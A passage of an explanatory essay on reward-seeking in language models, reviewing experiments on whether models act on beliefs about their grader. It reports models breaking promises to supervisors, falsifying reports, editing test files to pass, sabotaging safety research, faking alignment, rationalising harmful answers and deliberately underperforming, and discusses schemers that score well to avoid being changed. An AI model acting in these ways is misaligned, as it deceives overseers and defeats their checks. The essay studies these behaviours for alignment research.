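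They then tested something more important than coding style. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the opposite. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

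| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 points |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 points |

The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

This is the clearest evidence that some models act on beliefs about reward. The late model nearly always kept its promise if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A habit of finishing the task, or an intrinsic desire to finish it, should have led the model to break its promise whatever the grader rewarded. The model also didn't need to be rewarded for honesty before its behavior changed, whereas Holton and Berridge's creature can't lose its desire for strawberries without eating more of them.

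In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) also used documents to teach a model the preferences of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. They trained the model to exploit some of these preferences and tested it on others. According to Højmark and colleagues, it exploited those too. This is hard to explain by a stored value for each rewarded action, because the model had never been rewarded for exploiting the preferences it was tested on.

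The o3 results call for caution because they come from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Training on documents might also change more than the intended belief, and a model sometimes fails to recall what it has learned from them. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target for all three on short programming tasks. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think this model had learned its role less well than the others.

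### Cheaters that follow the grader's taste

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to pass tests by editing the test files, but they might have learned only that trick. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker might never cheat if it thinks honest work scores best.

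Redwood's first model, based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original model. The second, based on Kimi K2.5, had a gap of 15, compared with 2. A habit of editing test files gives a model no reason to write comprehensions for a grader that likes them. Learning to cheat apparently made both models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general, though the effect on the second was small.

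These results raise a problem for the belief account in its usual form, which starts with an existing desire for reward or pleasure. Psychological hedonists can say that people are born with this desire. A language model has presumably read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, but knowing what reward is doesn't make it want reward. If the o3 model came to care more about its grader during training, the reward signals probably helped to create that desire.

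The best explanation of o3's training may therefore combine the two accounts. The late model's wish to break its promise was instrumental, because it depended on a belief about the grader. But its desire for the grader's approval may have formed directly, which Turner allowed could happen if reward strengthens thoughts about reward. The growing gap might instead mean that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and found none adequate. It is also hard to see why better absorption would affect the grader's influence so much more than anyone else's.

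### Cheating with permission

In a study Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks for reward also misbehaved in unrelated situations. They cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research, and pretended to share their developers' aims. When the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but didn't develop this wider misbehaviour.

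Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings with a different model, Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and the prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. The models that learned to cheat soon did so nearly every time. The researchers then looked for misbehaviour in other scenarios. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could invent a compliance violation by a human colleague so that the firm would expand its AI programme.

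They combined the results into a misalignment score. In five training runs, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In other runs, they added a line to the prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models also learned to cheat, but their scores were close to those of models that had never learned to.

The model was rewarded for the same acts in both cases, so the difference must come from how it understood them. The direct account can explain this through Turner's claim that reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. A model that cheats without permission is acting on something like a willingness to ignore what people want, so reward strengthens that willingness. When the model has permission, the same cheating comes from a willingness to follow instructions, so reward strengthens that instead. Similarly, in Holton and Berridge's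 model, the A-signal attaches to whatever the creature thinks it is eating.

On the belief account, a model that exploits its reward without permission learns that graders reward going against people's wishes, and it expects the same in other settings. If the prompt permits the exploit, the model learns only that graders reward doing what the prompt allows.

Another of Jose and Stastny's experiments makes the belief account harder to defend. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults in their tests. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when the researchers argued with it. But when it learned to cheat without a permissive prompt, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than any of the ordinary cheating models. If the effect of learning to cheat depended on whether the model believed cheating was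 acceptable, the documents should have protected it as the prompt did.

Jose and Stastny suggest that the new belief was shallow. The model had probably learned from its original training text that cheating goes with bad character, and the documents didn't undo this. In a further experiment that supports this explanation, they trained the model on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, a connection it hadn't made before. After the model learned to cheat, it relied more on consequences when reasoning about ethical questions. Documents can therefore affect what a model learns from later rewards, but they may not override a strong existing association.

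The direct account offers another explanation: if reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to an action, permission matters only if the model is thinking about it at the time. A prompt includes the permission in every task, whereas the model may not think of a belief it learned from documents. Højmark and colleagues found that their models sometimes failed to use what they had learned from documents, although they could recall it when asked. Jose and Stastny's results don't show which explanation is right.

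A simpler theory uses neither beliefs nor desires. Wichers and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) sketches an account in which telling a language model to misbehave during training leaves it less to learn, an effect that resembles blocking in animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model cheats 20 per cent of the time normally and 90 per cent of the time when told to, and that training raises either rate to 100 per cent. Training then adds 80 percentage points without the instruction but only 10 with it. If that 10-point increase carries over fully to ordinary prompts, the model will cheat on them 30 per cent of the time instead of 100.

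But permitting misbehaviour in training doesn't always stop a model from learning it. A separate paper of the same name, Tan and colleagues' *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), describes models trained on examples of insecure code with a prompt that told them to be malicious. They behaved well with ordinary prompts but misbehaved when told that they were evil and, to some extent, even when told that they wrote secure code. The models learned from examples rather than rewards, so this is not direct evidence about reward signals, but it shows that a model can keep a tendency that appears only when something in the prompt resembles its training, somewhat as cues trigger an addict's craving.

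Others have had more trouble reproducing Anthropic's findings. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models. On average, the prompt that asked the model to cheat led to the most misalignment, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. In a discussion of the work, Golechha and colleagues agreed that low rates of misbehaviour and wide margins of error make it hard to conclude much from this result. Another replication is titled *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. How much cheating leads to other misbehaviour seems to depend a lot on the model and how it was trained.

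### Arguing that the rule doesn't apply

Khursheed and colleagues studied a model that had first learned a rule against cheating, instead of being told that cheating was acceptable. They taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation and never helping anyone cause serious harm, then trained it further with rewards for breaking the rules.

Training on exploitable coding tasks raised the original model's cheating rate on one test from 3 to 38 per cent, and the rules did little to stop the other models from learning to cheat too. The models with rules still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those they had trained on.

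Another experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, but only if the requests were rewritten as mathematics problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of new requests of this kind, while the models with rules did so for 60 per cent. After 120 steps, the rates were about equal.

By then, 92 per cent of the harmful answers from the models with rules came after reasoning that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Only 34 per cent of the original model's harmful answers came after this kind of reasoning.

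This is much like the shift of judgement that Levy attributes to addicts. But the original model came to answer about as often with far fewer such arguments, so a change of judgement doesn't seem necessary for the behaviour. The motive may produce the arguments rather than arise from them, much as a craving biases a person's thinking in Dill and Holton's account.

Reminding the models of their rules didn't bring the rate of harmful answers back close to its earlier level. This makes them look more like addicts than o3 does, since they had been taught the rules thoroughly. But training had just rewarded them for breaking those rules, so a model that wanted reward would still have a reason to give harmful answers after being reminded of the rules.

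### Three motives behind the same score

Training rewards what a model does, so it can't select between motives that lead to the same behaviour. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris start from this in their behavioural selection model, which treats training as selecting motives by the behaviour they produce. They consider three kinds of motive that training could select for.

Suppose three models each pass 95 of 100 tests in training. The first is a reward-seeker and passes them because it wants a high score. The second pursues a proxy and has come to want to pass tests as an end in itself. The third is a schemer, which wants something else and scores well so that its developers won't change it before it can get what it wants.

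The proxy-pursuer fits the direct account. The reward-seeker and the schemer both have instrumental desires of the kind the belief account describes, but the schemer wants reward itself only as a means. Once the grader is gone, the proxy-pursuer will still try to make tests pass, the reward-seeker has nothing clear to aim at, and the schemer may stop cooperating. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasizes that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later. It also notes that it omits an important possibility, that a model may change its own motives by reflecting on them.

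Turner warns that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal its main motive. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned graders about equally often, in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts. Yet in the test with the promise, the late checkpoint was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed, but someone who only counted mentions of graders could have missed this change.

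A model's reasoning may also leave things out. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs that its model Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This doesn't show whether the model wanted the grader's approval.

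The test with documents can separate a reward-seeker from a proxy-pursuer but not from a schemer, because reward-seekers and schemers both respond to information about what the grader rewards. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, an essay from the same project, suggests also changing a model's beliefs about whether graders can affect its long-term aims. A schemer should lose interest in pleasing a grader it believes can't affect those aims, while a model that wants approval for its own sake should not. The essay suggests that current models are probably closer to the second kind.

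### An experiment that would decide

Neither METR, in its prompts, nor Khursheed and colleagues, in their reminders, told a model that its cheating no longer earned reward. A more decisive experiment would start with a model that has learned to pass tests by editing the test files. Researchers would convince one copy that graders now detect such edits and score them zero, and convince another that graders still accept them. They would then give both copies new tasks without further reward. They could also lock the test files, or change the setting so that it no longer resembled training.

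| What training produced | The model learns that edits score zero | The test files are locked, but another trick would make the tests pass | The setting no longer resembles training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A desire for a high score | Stops editing at once | Uses the trick if it expects it to score well | Looks for whatever is scored there |
| An intrinsic desire for passing tests | Keeps editing until retrained | Uses the trick | Still tries to make tests pass |
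| A habit triggered by cues from training | Keeps editing until retrained | Doesn't use the trick | Rarely edits test files |

Existing studies cover parts of this table. Højmark and colleagues' late o3 model behaved as in the first row, since it acted differently when its beliefs about the grader changed. But Højmark and colleagues never told Redwood's models that editing test files no longer earned reward. The documents they gave those models didn't mention these exploits, and the models still tended to cheat after reading the documents. A single model could have a general desire to please its grader and also a habit, or an intrinsic desire, that would keep it editing test files after it learned that this scored zero.

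The models that learned to answer harmful requests show that behaviour can depend strongly on cues. After training, the original gpt-oss-20b answered far more harmful requests when they were written as mathematics and somewhat more when they were written as computer code, but hardly any more when they were phrased as a story or left in their original wording. However, the researchers had deliberately taught this dependence by penalising harmful answers to ordinary requests. A reward-seeker could also have learned the pattern by treating the mathematics as a sign that answering would be rewarded.

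The hardest part of the experiment would be making sure that the model believed the news. If it kept editing the files, it might have an intrinsic desire for passing tests, or it might have failed to recall the new fact while it was working. Researchers could look for the fact in its reasoning or internal activity, but even a model that remembers a fact may draw the wrong conclusion from it. The Apollo team once taught Kimi K2.5 that its abilities would be removed if it scored too well on a test, to see whether it would deliberately do badly. Sometimes it did, but because it believed that its abilities were already gone and that it was no longer clever enough to do well.
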